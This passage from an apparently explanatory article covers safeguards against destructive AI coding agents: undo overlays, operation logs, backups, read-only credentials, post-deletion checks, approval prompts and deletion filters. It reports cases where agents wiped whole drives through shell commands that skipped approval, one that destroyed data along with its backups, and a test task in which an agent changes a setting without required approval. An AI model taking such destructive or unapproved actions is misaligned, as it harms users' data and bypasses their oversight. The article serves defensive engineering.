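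2. The shell runs `git clean -f -d -x`. The layer records that `.env`, `build/`, `interviews.csv` and `notes/` are gone, but the real ones are still there.
3. The shell prints a summary of everything that changed.
4. The user keeps the changes, and the shell applies them to the real files, or discards them, and the shell throws the layer away.

The layer is more complete than a dry run because it contains every change the command made to the files, not just what the program's author thought to report. It also works with commands like `rmdir` that have no dry run. If the layer covers the whole drive, a quoting mistake shows up too, because the shell has run exactly the command the agent wrote.

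Gyawali and colleagues identify several drawbacks. Other programs can't access the changes until the user keeps them, and after that the user can't undo them. If the user puts off deciding, the layers pile up and slow down every file access. Changes to some special system files don't take effect in a layer.

They therefore propose an **inverse overlay**, which changes the real files immediately and saves the old versions in a layer. The user can keep working and undo a command much later, after noticing a problem. This suits agents, because a user who didn't write the command may take a while to discover what it did. The old versions take up disk space, so the shell eventually has to delete the oldest ones.

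Undoing one command can also break the result of a later one. If both changed the same file, version numbers can reveal the conflict. But if one command installs a package and the next installs another that depends on it, undoing only the first command breaks the second package, and the shell can't easily detect this.

NaSh is a design proposal, so we don't yet know how much its layers would slow a real agent or how often people would read the summaries. It also wouldn't have been available to the Cursor users. Cursor's staff say the product has no sandbox for terminal commands on Windows.

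### What an undo log misses

Some scaffolding already keeps a simpler record. OpenDev, the open-source agent described by Bui, records file changes in an operation log so that the user can roll them back. Such a log usually saves a file's old contents whenever the agent changes the file through one of its editing tools, and the scaffolding undoes the change by writing the old contents back.

The log covers only the changes that pass through those tools. If the agent runs `rm notes.txt` in the shell, the scaffolding receives the command and its output but may have no copy of the file. In the loss of the C: drive, Cursor recorded the user's approval when the agent deleted a file with its deletion tool, but the shell command that followed ran without an approval prompt. That command's deletions don't appear in Cursor's list of files deleted by AI, because the list tracks only the deletion tool.

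Giving an agent only a shell removes protections that file tools can provide. The file tools that Fan and colleagues removed for their bash-only runs blocked the agent from overwriting a file it hadn't read and tracked which files had changed. The scaffolding also rejected paths that led out of the project through a link, which might have helped with the junctions if the deletion had gone through a file tool.

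An undo log also helps only if someone notices the mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 edits to code files. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that located text by line number corrupted it 99.1% of the time without raising an error. Edits that quoted the text to replace failed cleanly, so the agent could detect the failure and try again.

Althoubi also built a program that checks shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. Such a check can find an invented flag, but `git clean -f -d -x` is a valid command. It was wrong only because the user wanted to keep some of the files.

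### Backups and restricted accounts

A backup protects against damage from shell commands as well as file tools, provided the agent can't delete it. At PocketOS, the agent had access to the backups, so one mistake destroyed both the data and the backups. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that no account available to an agent should be able to delete both the data and its backups, or shorten how long the backups are kept, and that this should be fixed before working on prompts or filters.

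The book also describes how to check this on a running agent. The operator lists every destructive action the agent can take without a new human decision, including actions through other services it can call. For each action, the operator notes which account allows it and what that account can affect, then tries it. The agent's ordinary account should be refused. A separate account with more rights should be able to perform the action, but not related destructive ones. The refusal has to come from the system that holds the data, since an instruction in the prompt doesn't block anything.

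Git is only a partial backup. It can restore only what the user has committed, and a repository on the same disk can be lost with the files. Backups also go out of date. If the last one ran at midnight and the agent deletes the database at six in the evening, the user loses 18 hours of changes. Someone should also try restoring a backup before it's needed.

A read-only credential prevents the loss instead of repairing it. An agent investigating a problem usually only needs to read, so the operator can start it with a read-only account and supply a second credential when it needs to change something. The disadvantage is that the agent has to stop and wait for the second credential.

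*WP-CLI Commands That Matter, and How AI Agents Use Them* (Dubey, 2026) describes a setup for the website software WordPress in which the agent runs a small wrapper program instead of the real `wp` command. The wrapper lets the agent list plugins and preview updates, but blocks it from installing the updates or querying the database. Dubey also gives each site a short name, so the agent types `wp @staging plugin list`. The command then shows which site it will affect, which makes it easier for a person or a filter to catch a mix-up like the one at PocketOS. The name alone doesn't stop the agent from changing a site, however. Dubey's sample configuration also has a `@production` entry with an administrator's username, and an agent that shouldn't change the live site shouldn't have that entry.

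### What read-back has to look at

Read-back can't restore a deleted file, but it can limit how much an agent destroys before it stops. This works best when the agent deletes in small batches and checks after each one. Read-back would not have helped with a single command that emptied a drive in 40 seconds.

The check also has to cover more than the intended target. The agents in both Cursor incidents checked whether the folder they wanted to delete was gone. In July it was still there and the exit code was 32, so the agent concluded that the cleanup had failed. But the error output listed paths unrelated to the temporary folder, such as `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`. Retrying then could have made things worse.

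After a deletion, an agent should therefore also check something that should have stayed the same, such as the number of files in the parent folder or the free space on the disk. If the result is far off, the agent should stop writing to the disk and tell the user. On many solid-state drives, the computer soon erases the space that deleted files occupied, which leaves little to recover.

### What nobody can undo

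These methods restore only data that the user controls. If an agent sends an email, the recipient has it. If it makes a payment, the user can ask for a refund, but that is a new transaction, which the other side may refuse. A request to another company's service changes records on that company's computers, which the user's overlay and backups don't cover. Gyawali and colleagues add that such a request can leak private data, and no later command can take that data back.

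*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) includes a task in which an agent may change a system only after a review board approves. If the agent changes a setting without approval, it can easily change it back, but it has still broken the rule. A log that labels the command as reversible would be correct about the setting but would not show the violation.

Actions such as sending an email or making a payment need a preview or a person's approval first. NaSh would block network access by default and let the user allow it for particular commands. An email program could save a draft and send it in a separate step. The approval request should show the recipient and full text of an email, or the payee and amount of a payment, because a person can't judge "Allow this command?" without them.

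### When people approve everything

Approval protects the user only if someone reads the request. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But if most are harmless, a person who approves everything is nearly always right, which makes it hard to stay attentive.

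After the user lost the C: drive, Cursor's staff advised them to switch on "Ask Every Time", which requires approval for each shell command. Someone on the forum objected that people would soon confirm without looking, and suggested asking only about forced or recursive deletions. The staff agreed that this was the right direction.

Those commands are hard to define. Cursor's existing deletion protection mainly catches `rm`. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) gives a much broader written rule, which covers `find -delete`, `git clean -f`, deletions inside a Python script, emptying a file, and `DELETE` in a database. But it also covers `rm` on folders that the agent can rebuild in seconds, so prompting every time the rule matches would bring back many of the prompts for harmless commands. The rule exempts moving files to a recoverable trash folder, which suggests an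 easier solution for everyday cleanup, where the agent uses the trash and the user gets a prompt only for permanent deletion.

The user who lost the D: drive wrote a filter that combines several of these ideas. It runs before each shell command and gives one of three answers:

| Answer | When |
| --- | --- |
| Refuse | The target is a whole drive, the shell is currently inside the folder to be deleted, or the path ends in the dangerous `\"` |
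| Ask the user | Any other deletion |
| Allow | Everything else |

Cursor's staff called such filters the strongest protection available on Windows, but the user acknowledges that they have limits. By default, Cursor still runs the command if the filter crashes.
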